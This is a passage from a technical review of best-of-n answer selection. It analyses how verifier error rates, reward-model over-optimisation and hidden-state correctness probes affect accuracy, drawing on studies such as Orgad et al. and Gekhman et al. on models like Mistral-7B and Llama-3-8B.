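This applies when correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the larger spread. In the example, $n^\star$ is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.25 instead of 1.5, $K$ would be 0.73 and $n^\star$ would be about 3,000. That change barely affects the AUROC but moves the turning point by a factor of about 400. The formula gives only the rough scale of the peak, and it ignores $p$.

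In general, $K$ determines whether a second sample helps, and the upper tails of the two distributions determine what happens in the long run. Because the early and long-run effects can differ, Yano and colleagues distinguish four typical curves. Accuracy can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or dip before it rises. The dip occurs when correct answers usually score below wrong ones but occasionally get very high scores.

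Tails are also hard to measure, since few answers land there. Iyengar predicted best-of-*n* accuracy on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, where a language model had scored the candidate fixes. The predictions were 5 points too high when they used the tails observed in a small labelled sample, and 7 points too low when they used the tails of a normal distribution instead.

### Verifiers that accept or reject

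Some verifiers only pass or fail an answer, and a probe becomes one of these when someone applies a threshold to its score. Suppose it accepts correct answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, and the system returns a random accepted candidate. If it returns nothing when every candidate fails, and this counts as an error, Iyengar's formula for the accuracy is

$$S_n = \frac{tp}{q}\,\big[1-(1-q)^n\big], \qquad q = tp+f(1-p)$$

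Here $q$ is the probability that the verifier accepts a sample. The bracket is the chance that it accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as *n* grows. The fraction in front is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which doesn't depend on *n* at all. Accuracy therefore tends to

$$\frac{tp}{tp+f(1-p)}$$

With $p=0.1$, $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, this ceiling is $0.09/0.18 = 0.5$. Accuracy is 27% with four samples, 43% with ten and 49.9% with thirty, and more samples never raise it above 50%. Coverage with thirty samples is 96%, and the verifier's within-question AUROC is high, at 0.90 with ties counted as half.

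The ceiling depends on the verifier only through the ratio $f/t$. On a question this hard, raising $t$ from 0.9 to 1 would lift the ceiling to just 53%, while cutting $f$ from 0.1 to 0.01 would lift it to 91%. A stricter threshold can therefore raise the ceiling even if it rejects many correct answers, provided it reduces $f$ by a larger factor than $t$. It also requires more samples, because getting one accepted answer takes $1/q$ samples on average.

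Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse a sampler that keeps drawing answers until the verifier accepts one. When nothing limits how far it can depart from the model's usual answers, their result implies a gain over a random pick of

$$\frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{q}$$

In the example, the gain is 0.4, which raises accuracy from 10% to 50%. For a pass-or-fail verifier, the difference $t-f$ (Youden's index) equals $2K-1$, so the numerator equals the gain from two candidates. Dividing by $q$ accounts for further draws.

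The ceiling hardly matters when *n* is small. As long as $n \times f$ is far below 1, the verifier will probably not accept any wrong answer, and accuracy stays close to what the same verifier would reach without false acceptances. Once it accepts a candidate, drawing more for that question doesn't help, because a random choice among accepted answers is no more accurate than the first one accepted. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping at the first acceptance gave about the same success rate and used 5% to 25% less of the budget.

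In software, unit tests often serve as the verifier. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that tests that pass some wrong programs put an upper limit on accuracy, regardless of the compute budget. When returning a wrong program was worse than returning nothing, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Differences in question difficulty can explain this. With the same $t$ and $f$, a question with $p=0.5$ usually gets an acceptance within a few tries, and 90% of accepted answers are right. With $p=0.01$, acceptances take longer and only 8% of them are right. As sampling continues, newly accepted answers come increasingly from hard questions, so a larger share of them are wrong.

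Using several verifiers helps only if their combined verdict lowers $f/t$. Iyengar compared one call to a language-model judge, chosen at random from a pool of eight, with the majority verdict of nine such calls. On MATH-500, the majority accepted more correct answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%), and final accuracy barely changed. Many of the wrong answers got past most of the judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the extra calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidates. Averaging several probes should have the same limit if they all rely on the same misleading feature.

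When the top-scoring answer is selected, accuracy depends on the precision at the very top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than the average precision of all answers above a threshold. Iyengar also tested a score that combines many weak verifiers. Picking its top answer from 4 to 64 candidates gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% when selecting with the judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call. The verifiers differ as well as the selection rules, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of taking the top score.

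In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) study a toy case in which the model is equally likely to give a correct or a wrong answer and the verifier beats chance on both. They prove that rejecting wrong answers more reliably raises best-of-*n* accuracy whenever *n* is at least two. They use this result to justify filtering candidates with a calculator-like tool before a small model scores them.

### A verifier with a known error rate

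Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, directly measured the harm from verifier errors. OLMo-2-0425-1B, a model with a billion parameters, answered 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each. Hou took a program that compares each final answer with the reference and reversed a fixed share of its verdicts at random. The candidate answers stayed the same, so only the verifier changed.

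| Selection rule | Accuracy with 32 candidates |
|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| Verifier that checks only the answer's format | 21.3% |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |
| One random sample | 20.9% |

The perfect verifier matches coverage, as expected. Reversing one in ten of its verdicts removes 43% of the possible gain over a random sample. Reversing three in ten leaves only 14% of that gain, and majority vote is then 17 points better than the verifier. The format check measures a real property of the response, but that property has so little connection to correctness that the check is no more useful than a coin flip.

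If only one of the 32 answers to a question is correct, a verifier with a 10% error rate accepts about three of the 31 wrong answers on average. Even if it also accepts the correct answer, that answer is one of about four accepted. Choosing at random among the accepted answers returns the correct one about 27% of the time overall.

The ceiling formula explains the results only if it is applied to each question separately. With the average $p$ of 0.209, it predicts 70% for the verifier with 10% errors and 38% for the one with 30% errors, well above the measured 53% and 29%. But $p$ varies widely between questions, and on 23% of them none of the 32 answers was correct. For any verifier with $t$ above $f$, the ceiling rises steeply with $p$ at first and then flattens, so very easy questions can't make up for very hard ones.

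Hou's random errors are also a pessimistic assumption for large *n*, because the verifier can make a new mistake on every differently worded response. Suppose instead that the verifier always gives the same verdict to the same answer, and that the model has one correct and one wrong answer to each question, with $p=0.1$ as before. If the verifier judges each of the two correctly on 90% of questions, it reaches about 82% with enough samples, not 50%. It gets some questions wrong every time, but on most questions it never accepts the wrong answer, however many samples are drawn. Real probes probably fall in between, since their scores vary somewhat with an answer's wording.

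The same corrupted verifier did far less harm as a training signal. When Hou trained the model using verdicts with 10% errors as rewards, the two runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement from perfect verdicts. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, so random errors largely cancel out, whereas selection relies on the single verdict for the top-ranked answer. The perfect-reward comparison comes from a single run, and the experiment covers one small model on one task, so the exact percentages may not generalize.

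### Why high scores attract errors

Each score depends partly on whether the answer is right and partly on error, so choosing the highest score favours answers with large upward errors as well as correct ones. If the scores were pure noise, the best of thirty would average about two standard deviations above the mean, yet that answer would be no more likely to be correct than any other. When *n* is large, the winning score will therefore almost always be high. For the same reason, a probability that was accurate for single answers may be too high for the selected answer.

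Over-optimisation occurs when a system's score on a proxy, such as a probe or a reward model, keeps rising while the quality that the proxy is meant to measure stops improving or declines. Cobbe and colleagues saw this with their text verifier on GSM8K, where accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. They suspected that a larger search is more likely to find a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

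*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied the effect systematically. A "gold" reward model stood in for human judges and labelled the data used to train proxy reward models. The experiments optimised against a proxy, using either best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning, and checked the gold score. The gold score first rises like the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and later declines, according to the summary by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. KL divergence measures how far the distribution of returned answers has moved from the model's original distribution.

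For best-of-*n* with no tied scores, the KL divergence is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 2.5 for 32 candidates and 5.9 for a thousand. It grows with the logarithm of *n*, so doubling a large sample adds only 0.7. A decline may therefore not show up in experiments that stop at a few dozen candidates.

Aouad and colleagues add the amount of training data to the picture. In their theory, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

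$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; D\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $D$ is the largest KL divergence allowed. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted well (R² between 97% and 99%). Since $D$ is about $\log n$ for best-of-*n*, the number of candidates worth drawing should grow roughly in proportion to the number of training comparisons. A probe trained on a thousand questions might then support fewer candidates than one trained on a hundred thousand. But their gold scores measure quality on a continuous scale, and nobody in this work tested a linear probe or right-or-wrong answers, so this is only a plausible guess for correctness probes.

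*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a similar warning based on theory. It bounds the gap between best-of-*n* and a better policy in terms of *n*, the reward model's error and how well the model's samples cover good answers, and proves that the gap can grow with *n*. According to the paper, a larger *n* makes the sample more likely to contain a good answer, but also makes the selection rely more on the score. Best-of-*n* can limit that reliance only by lowering *n*, which also reduces coverage.

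Yano and colleagues propose a way to use only a question's scores, without labels, to decide when to stop sampling. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, treat the higher one as the correct answers, and compute $n^\star$ from the fit. The method's weakness is its assumption that the higher group is correct. If the model often gives a wrong answer that the probe overrates, the method will treat the wrong answers as correct, and those are the questions where stopping early matters most. The two groups might also differ in wording instead of correctness. The paper reports that tests on synthetic data and on the scores of real reward models agreed with the theory, but the method would need separate testing on probes.

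A more dependable method is to sample many candidates for each labelled validation question, compute the accuracy at several values of *n* by drawing smaller subsets, and choose the best *n*. Predicting accuracy beyond the tested range is less reliable. On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar's detailed model of the score distribution was off by 3.3 points on average when extrapolating best-of-*n* accuracy to as many as 16 candidates, while a simple power-law curve was off by 1.6.

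## When does the probe help most?

A probe helps most on questions where the right answer appears among the model's samples but isn't the most common one. The best-known evidence is Orgad and colleagues' experiment, which included the Blaenavon example. However, they grouped the questions using the same samples the probe chose from, which makes the pattern look stronger than it is.

### The experiment

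Orgad and colleagues released their paper in October 2024 and published it at ICLR in 2025. They tested two base models, Mistral-7B (September 2023) and Llama-3-8B (April 2024), and two instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (December 2023) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct (April 2024). All four are small and old by the standards of 2026, and later tests of the idea have given mixed results. For example, Yudin's pairwise probe beat majority vote by about five points on trivia but by less than one on mathematics.

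The test questions came from TriviaQA (about 10,000), Winobias (1,500) and Math (650). Each Winobias sentence names two people by profession, such as a developer and a designer, and the right answer sometimes goes against the gender stereotype.

They sampled and selected answers in the same way as for the Welsh question, with 30 candidates each time. They stopped at 30 because coverage had roughly levelled off by then, and they kept the temperature at 1 because lower settings generally gave less truthful answers. Each task had its own probe, and they compared its choices with greedy decoding, a random candidate and majority vote.

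The aim was to test whether a model's hidden states agree with its answers. If the probe's choices were about as accurate as greedy decoding, the model would already be giving the answers that its hidden states mark as correct. A clear difference in accuracy in either direction would mean that the hidden states and the answers disagree.

### Sorting questions by their samples

To see where the probe made a difference, Orgad and colleagues sorted the questions by what the 30 samples looked like:

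| Type | Threshold | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| A: refuses to answer | The model declines in at least half of the samples | |
| B: consistently correct | At least half of the samples are right | B1: all are right. B2: most are right |
| C: consistently incorrect | At least half of the samples give the same wrong answer | C1: the right answer never appears. C2: it appears at least once |
| D: two competing answers | A right and a wrong answer each appear at least 5 times, and their counts differ by 5 or less | |
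| E: many answers | The samples contain more than 10 different answers | E1: the right answer never appears. E2: it appears at least once |

These types cover 96% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's errors on TriviaQA. They overlap by design. If one wrong answer appears 15 times and the other 15 samples are all different, the question belongs to both C and E. In the paper's example of two competing answers, the model was asked which letter appears in no US state's name and answered Q 15 times and X 15 times. By the stated thresholds, that question also counts as both consistently correct and consistently incorrect. The types' accuracies therefore can't simply be averaged to get the overall accuracy.

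Here are the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA:

| Questions | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| Mostly wrong, but right at least once (C2) | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |
| Two competing answers (D) | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| Many answers, at least one right (E2) | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% |
| Mostly correct (B2) | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |

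Orgad and colleagues conclude that the probe helps most when the model shows no preference for the right answer. In the text, they attribute some of the large gains to type E1, but this must be a slip, because E1 questions have no correct candidate to select. Their tables show those gains in E2.

### How much of the pattern comes from the sorting?

Majority vote scores 0% on the mostly wrong questions (C2) because of how they are defined. One wrong answer makes up at least half of the samples on each of these questions, so the vote returns it (apart from possible ties). The vote is nearly always right on the mostly correct questions (B2) for the same reason. The types therefore sort questions largely by whether voting works, and almost any selector that sometimes departs from the vote will beat it on C2 and lose to it on B2. For example, random choice scores 15% on C2 and 83% on B2, where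 the vote scores 99%.

Within one type, random choice is a more informative baseline than the vote. Coverage is 100% for all four types in the table, so we can calculate how much of the gap between random choice and a perfect selector the probe closes. It closes 45% of the gap on mostly wrong questions, 60% on questions with two competing answers, 46% on those with many answers and 35% on mostly correct ones. The probe improves on random choice for every type, but closes the least of the gap where the model is usually right. These shares vary much less than the probe's results against the vote, which include a 53-point gain in C2 and a 10-point loss in B2.

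The formula for best-of-*n* accuracy can be used to estimate how well the probe must rank candidates to reach its 53% accuracy on mostly wrong questions. Suppose 15% of the candidates for each of these questions are right, and the scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. With 30 candidates, a within-question AUROC of 0.76 then gives 53% accuracy. The probe could therefore get this result even if it scored the wrong answer higher in about a quarter of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

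Under the same assumptions, with 83% of the candidates right, accuracy on the mostly correct questions should be about 98%, but the probe reached only 89%. This may be because candidates with the same answer get similar scores. If the probe scores a particular wrong answer too high, 25 copies of the right answer help much less than 25 correct candidates with independent scores would.

Whether the probe beats the vote overall depends on how common each type of question is. If every question were either mostly wrong or mostly correct, this probe would win if there was at least one mostly wrong question for every five mostly correct ones. With the base Mistral-7B, the probe gets only 27% of the mostly wrong trivia questions right and does 9 points worse than the vote on the mostly correct ones, so it would need at least one mostly wrong question for every three mostly correct ones.

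### Is the probe better than voting overall?

For a fair comparison with voting, we need the results on all questions, because this doesn't involve sorting them by whether the vote succeeds.

| Task | Model | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe | Probe minus majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 63% | 54% | 65% | 62% | −3 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 66% | 58% | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% | +4 |
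| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69% | 67% | 71% | 73% | +2 |
| Math | Mistral-7B | 25% | 36% | 49% | 60% | +11 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 30% | 47% | 62% | 70% | +8 |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 55% | 52% | 57% | 70% | +13 |
| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 89% | 87% | 91% | 91% | 0 |
| Winobias | Mistral-7B | 69% | 58% | 62% | 83% | +21 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 73% | 61% | 66% | 84% | +18 |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 77% | 77% | 77% | 79% | +2 |
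| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75% | 74% | 76% | 83% | +7 |

The probe beats the vote nine times, ties twice and loses once. The published uncertainties on TriviaQA are below half a point, so the base Mistral-7B's 3-point loss and the Instruct version's 4-point gain are probably both real. On Math and Winobias, the uncertainties are typically one or two points, so the 2-point gain on Winobias could be noise.

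On trivia, the probe improves on random choice by 8 points for the base Mistral model and 7 for the Instruct version. Voting improves on random choice by 11 points for the base model but only 3 for the Instruct version. The probe therefore beats voting only for the Instruct version, mainly because voting works much better for the base model. This is probably because the base model's errors are more scattered, so the right answer can win with fewer votes. Extra training to follow instructions may make a model's samples more alike, including its mistakes.

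The probe's gain over greedy decoding can overstate how much the probe itself contributes. For the base Mistral-7B, the probe raises accuracy on Math from 25% to 60%. But choosing a candidate at random already improves on the greedy answer by 11 points, and voting, which needs no labelled answers, adds another 13. The probe adds the remaining 11. On Winobias, however, greedy decoding is more accurate than voting for both base models, and the probe beats greedy decoding by 14 points for Mistral and 11 for Llama.

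The results on mostly wrong questions also vary between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model featured in the paper's main text, has the most striking result on trivia:

| Mostly wrong TriviaQA questions | Random | Probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 27% | 7 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 35% | 17 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15% | 53% | 38 points |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22% | 43% | 21 points |

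On Math, Mistral-7B-Instruct does better still. The probe selects the right answer on 82% of the mostly wrong problems, while random choice gets 20%.

### Some missing baselines

A useful control would list the distinct answers to each question and choose one at random, ignoring how often each appeared. If one answer appears 29 times and another once, and one of them is correct, this rule is right half the time, whereas choosing among all 30 samples at random would pick the rare answer only 1 time in 30. Orgad and colleagues didn't test this rule, so the following is reasoning, not an experimental finding.

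Some of the probe's advantage on mostly wrong questions could come simply from giving less weight to how often an answer appears. In the five such questions that the paper prints, the right answer appears between one and four times in 30 samples, so picking one of the 30 at random would be right 7% of the time on average. Picking at random among the distinct answers would be right 21% to 37% of the time, depending on how many different answers are in the samples the paper doesn't list. We can't tell from these five questions how well this second method would do on all C2 questions, but it might do much better than picking a sample at random.

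Winobias gives a cleaner test because each sentence has only two professions to choose between. If the model names one of the two each time, the distinct-answer rule scores 50% on every mixed question. On mostly wrong questions, the probe scores 54% with Mistral-7B-Instruct, with an uncertainty of nearly 7 points, so it can't be distinguished from the rule. With the other three models it scores 65% to 70%, which is clearly better. On mostly correct questions, the probes reach 89% to 94%. Ignoring frequency alone therefore can't explain the results.

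The probe is also trained on labelled answers from the same task, about 2,000 for Math and 1,500 for Winobias, while the three baselines use no labels. A fairer comparison would train a rival method on the same examples, for instance by finetuning the model or by training a scorer that uses only the text.

A third possible advantage is specific to trivia. The 30 candidates may have been processed like the training answers, with a string search for the reference answer locating the right answers and a language model locating the wrong ones. If so, small differences in which token the probe read could help it recognise the right answer. The size of this effect, if it exists, is unknown.

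### Can a user tell which questions will benefit?

The error types depend on the reference answer, so a user who doesn't have it can't switch from the vote to the probe only on mostly wrong questions. If 27 samples give one answer and three give another, for example, the user can't tell whether the model is mostly right or mostly wrong. The user can see a near-even split or a long list of different answers without the reference, but the right answer may not be among the samples.

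Orgad and colleagues tried to predict the type from the hidden states of the greedy answer, using a separate probe for each type. On TriviaQA, the AUROC across the four models was only 0.59 to 0.67 for recognising consistently incorrect questions, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with many answers. So on trivia, the questions where the vote is most misleading are hard to recognise from the hidden states. Consistent errors were easier to recognise on Winobias (0.79 to 0.90) and, for most of the models, on Math (0.69 to 0.91). Combining the probe with the vote avoids having to choose between them for each question.

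### Does the model know the answer?

Orgad and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that a model may encode the right answer and still repeatedly generate a wrong one. They suggest that this could happen because models are trained to predict likely text, and the likely answer isn't always the true one. They present selection with a probe as a diagnostic tool rather than a remedy, although their appendix lists it among possible treatments for consistent errors.

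The data also allow a weaker reading, that the hidden states contain some evidence about correctness that the frequency of the answers doesn't reflect, and that a classifier trained on labelled answers can use it. On this reading, the model need not have settled on the right answer internally. Even in the featured case, the probe chooses wrongly on 47% of the questions that the model mostly answers wrong.

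In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested how much of this evidence requires access to the hidden states. They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 600 valid logical conclusions and 600 made invalid by a single change of meaning, and asked whether each one followed from its premises. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, even for types of argument it hadn't been trained on.

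But most of that information was already in the model's output. The difference between the logits for "YES" and "NO" had an AUROC of 0.887 with no training. The model always answered "YES" because this difference was always above zero, even though it was usually higher for valid conclusions. Moving the threshold raised accuracy to 81%. For the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.01 higher than that of the logits.

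Selection uses only the order of the scores, so a badly placed threshold doesn't matter. An obvious baseline is therefore to ask the model whether each of the 30 candidates is correct and rank them by P(True). Orgad and colleagues didn't include this in the selection experiment, but their results on greedy answers suggest that it wouldn't have matched the probe, at least for Mistral-7B-Instruct. On Winobias, for example, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.92 for the probe. These AUROCs compare answers to different questions, so the results could differ when ranking candidates for the same question.

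Villuri and colleagues also had models write conclusions themselves, which is closer to the trivia experiment. They compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness. When they labelled answers by matching keywords, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. When two stronger language models labelled a 4-billion-parameter model's answers by a strict standard of correctness, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. Many of the wrong answers were fragments or half-finished conclusions, which the text classifier could recognise without hidden states.

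This objection is probably weaker for trivia, since "Caerleon" looks as complete an answer as "Blaenavon". It may matter more for mathematics, where a wrong solution can be visibly muddled. But the models wrote their trivia responses freely, so hedging or odd wording around the name could still give a clue. Training a text-only scorer on the same labelled answers and applying it to the same 30 candidates would show how much the hidden states add.

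Errors that a model repeats every time are harder for a probe to detect. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all give the same wrong answer. They compared equal numbers of self-consistent errors and errors that varied between samples, pairing each set with the same number of correct answers. The probes were small neural networks that read the last token. Across four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions), the probes' AUROC was 0.86 to 0.96 on varying errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones.

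On self-consistent errors, the probes were still much better than a method that measures how much the samples disagree, which was close to chance or worse. So hidden states contain evidence that repeated sampling misses, but less of it when the model is consistently wrong. This may partly explain why the probe does worse on questions where most samples are wrong than on questions with two competing answers. However, Tan and colleagues compared single answers to different questions rather than choosing among candidates for one question.

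They also found that larger models made fewer varying errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. They compared Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. If this pattern continues, self-consistent errors, which are harder to detect with a probe, will make up more of the remaining errors in larger models. Sampling at a higher temperature might still produce a right answer to some of the questions with self-consistent errors, but on others the probe would have no right answer to select.

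Different models often make different self-consistent errors. At most 29% of Qwen2.5-7B's were shared by any of the five other models that Tan and colleagues checked. They therefore fed Qwen2.5-7B's answers to a second model and combined a probe on that model's hidden states with the original probe. With Llama-3.1-70B as the second model, the AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent trivia errors rose from 0.87 to 0.95. This suggests that at least some of the evidence that these answers were wrong was easier to find in Llama-3.1-70B than in Qwen2.5-7B.

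## What if the right answer is rarely or never sampled?

On hard questions, a selector can lose more accuracy because the right answer is missing from the samples than because it picks a wrong answer over a right one. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues measured both losses by sampling 1,000 answers to each question. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong. When they added the right answer to the list by hand, their probe sometimes scored it highest, even though the model had never produced it.

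### A thousand answers per question

The study asked models to answer about 1,700 questions from memory. The questions were about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and came from EntityQuestions, a collection made by filling templates such as "Who is [X] married to?" with facts from a public database. Each has one clear answer that is hard to guess, whereas a model could get some questions about capital cities right by luck, because there are only about 200 capitals.

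The three main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each gave one greedy answer per question and 1,000 more at temperature 1, and a larger language model labelled the answers as correct or incorrect. On 64% of the questions, the exact wording of the dataset's reference answer didn't appear among the samples, so Gekhman and colleagues added it. The share of questions with no correct sample was lower, at 56%, because a model sometimes gave the right answer in other words.

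Drawing more samples would have helped little. On the author questions, the last 200 of Mistral's 1,000 samples added new answers with a combined probability of only 0.3%. An answer with a 0.3% chance per sample has only a 5% chance of being absent from all 1,000, so most absent answers are probably rarer than that. If the right answer has a probability of 1 in 100,000, it takes about 69,000 samples to have an even chance of seeing it at least once.

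The models replied with only a name, so every repeat of a name has the same hidden state. Unlike in the Blaenavon example, a wrong answer therefore gets one score, whether it appears once or 900 times.

### What counts as hidden knowledge?

Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a method of scoring answers. For one question, their measure $K$ is the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. This is the within-question AUROC, except that each distinct answer counts once and a tie counts as a failure. The full definition averages $K$ over different phrasings of the question, but the experiment used one phrasing to limit computation.

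An external scorer can use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. Three external scorers were tested: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). An internal scorer can also use the model's intermediate computations, as a probe does. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal scorer has a higher average $K$ than every external scorer, by a statistically significant margin.

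The probe had the highest average $K$ for all three models on all four types of question. P(True) was always the best external scorer. The probe's $K$ was higher than P(True)'s by 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, an average of 40%. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the gap for Qwen3-32B was 12.5%. These differences are relative, so if P(True) ranked half of the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly.

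Gekhman and colleagues call their estimate of the gap between internal and external scorers a lower bound because a better internal scorer might widen it. But the definition compares the probe with every possible external scorer, and they tested only three, so a better external one could shrink the gap.

### How much accuracy did the probe add?

The table shows the percentage of questions on which each rule returned a correct answer.

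| Selection rule | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Random candidate | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Perfect selector | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |
| Probe, with the reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |

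The paper reports a 12% improvement over greedy decoding. This figure is relative, and the absolute gain is 2.5 percentage points. The probe beats majority vote by 1.7 points and the most probable answer by 1.4. The published comparison leaves out P(True), even though it was the best external scorer, so we can't tell whether asking the model about each candidate would have worked as well as the probe.

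The perfect selector's accuracy equals the coverage. Out of every 100 questions, the probe gets about 24 right. On another 21, it picks a wrong answer although a correct one is among the samples. On the remaining 56, none of the samples is correct (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). So even with 1,000 samples, nearly three-quarters of the errors occur because there is no correct answer to pick.

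Some of the 21 selection errors may be unavoidable. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model can get some right answers by guessing when it makes 1,000 attempts. A probe may be unable to recognise these lucky guesses.

In the last row of the table, the reference answer is added to the samples, so the right answer is always available. A perfect selector would then score 100%, but the probe reaches only 32%. That is 8.3 points more than the ordinary probe, a gain the paper describes as a further 40% relative to greedy decoding. Both better sampling and better scoring are needed here.

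### The model with the largest gap gained the least

Gemma has the largest hidden-knowledge gap, 57%, and the highest coverage, but selecting answers with the probe raises its accuracy only one point above greedy decoding. Llama's gap is 14%, yet its accuracy rises by 3.3 points.

As the earlier example with five answers showed, a higher $K$ doesn't guarantee that the top answer is right. With a longer list, $K$ can rise much more while the top answer stays wrong. Suppose a question has one right answer and 40 wrong ones. If a scorer ranks the right answer 21st, $K$ is 0.5. If a probe ranks it second, $K$ rises to 0.975, a relative gain of 95%, but the selected answer is still wrong.

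Gemma's results fit this explanation. The probe's accuracy with Gemma rises by only 3.9 points when the reference answer is on the list, compared with 9.1 for Llama and 11.9 for Mistral. Gemma's probe must therefore often rank the right answer above most wrong answers but below at least one. The gap also depends on the external scorers, so a model whose token probabilities rank answers badly can have a large gap without an especially good probe.

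### The Volvo B58

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Label | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | right | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | right | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | wrong | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
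| BMW engines | wrong | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | wrong | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | wrong | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. The probe orders all eight correctly, so $K$ is 1. P(True) orders five correctly, and the generation probability orders three correctly.

The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples, but "Volvo" did, and the judge accepted it. So 1,000 samples were enough to include a correct answer, but 30 would have about a 30% chance of including "Volvo". Greedy decoding and majority vote both return "BMW". Among the answers Gemma produced, P(True) would select "BMW Group" and the probe would narrowly select "Volvo", by 0.080 to 0.065.

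At a threshold of 0.5, the probe would reject all six answers. It also scores the two right answers very differently, so something besides correctness must affect the scores. Wording is one possibility, because every right answer in the probe's training set exactly matched the reference wording.

Another weakness of the example as evidence of knowledge is that both right answers repeat a word from the question. A scorer that favoured repeated words would get this question right without any information about buses.

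### Right answers that never appeared

On 9% of the questions, the probe scored the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues found that 7.2% of the questions met a stricter definition: none of the 1,000 samples contained a correct answer in any wording, the model's probability of generating the reference answer was below 1%, and $K$ was perfect.

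The probability condition probably excludes very little. An answer with a 1% chance per sample would be missing from all 1,000 samples for only about one question in 23,000. Much of the drop from 9% to 7.2% may instead come from questions like the Volvo one, where the model gave a right answer in different wording.

The 7.2% of all questions is about 13% of the questions with no right answer among the samples. Random scoring would do much worse if the list is long. With 50 distinct wrong answers, for instance, it would put the reference answer first about 2% of the time. But the probe still usually can't identify the right answer when the model never produces it.

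A preference for the reference wording could inflate the 13%, since the added answer always has that wording. The text-only classifiers performed at chance, which is evidence against a crude preference of this kind, but they might have missed subtler cues. Adding wrong names in the same database format would test this more directly.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, one reason a model might encode an answer it never produces. Training after the initial text-prediction stage may concentrate probability on a single answer and make other plausible answers very rare.

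### Does a high score mean that the model knows the answer?

A probe and the model's output can disagree for several reasons. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, separate three cases by comparing how confident the probe and the output are:
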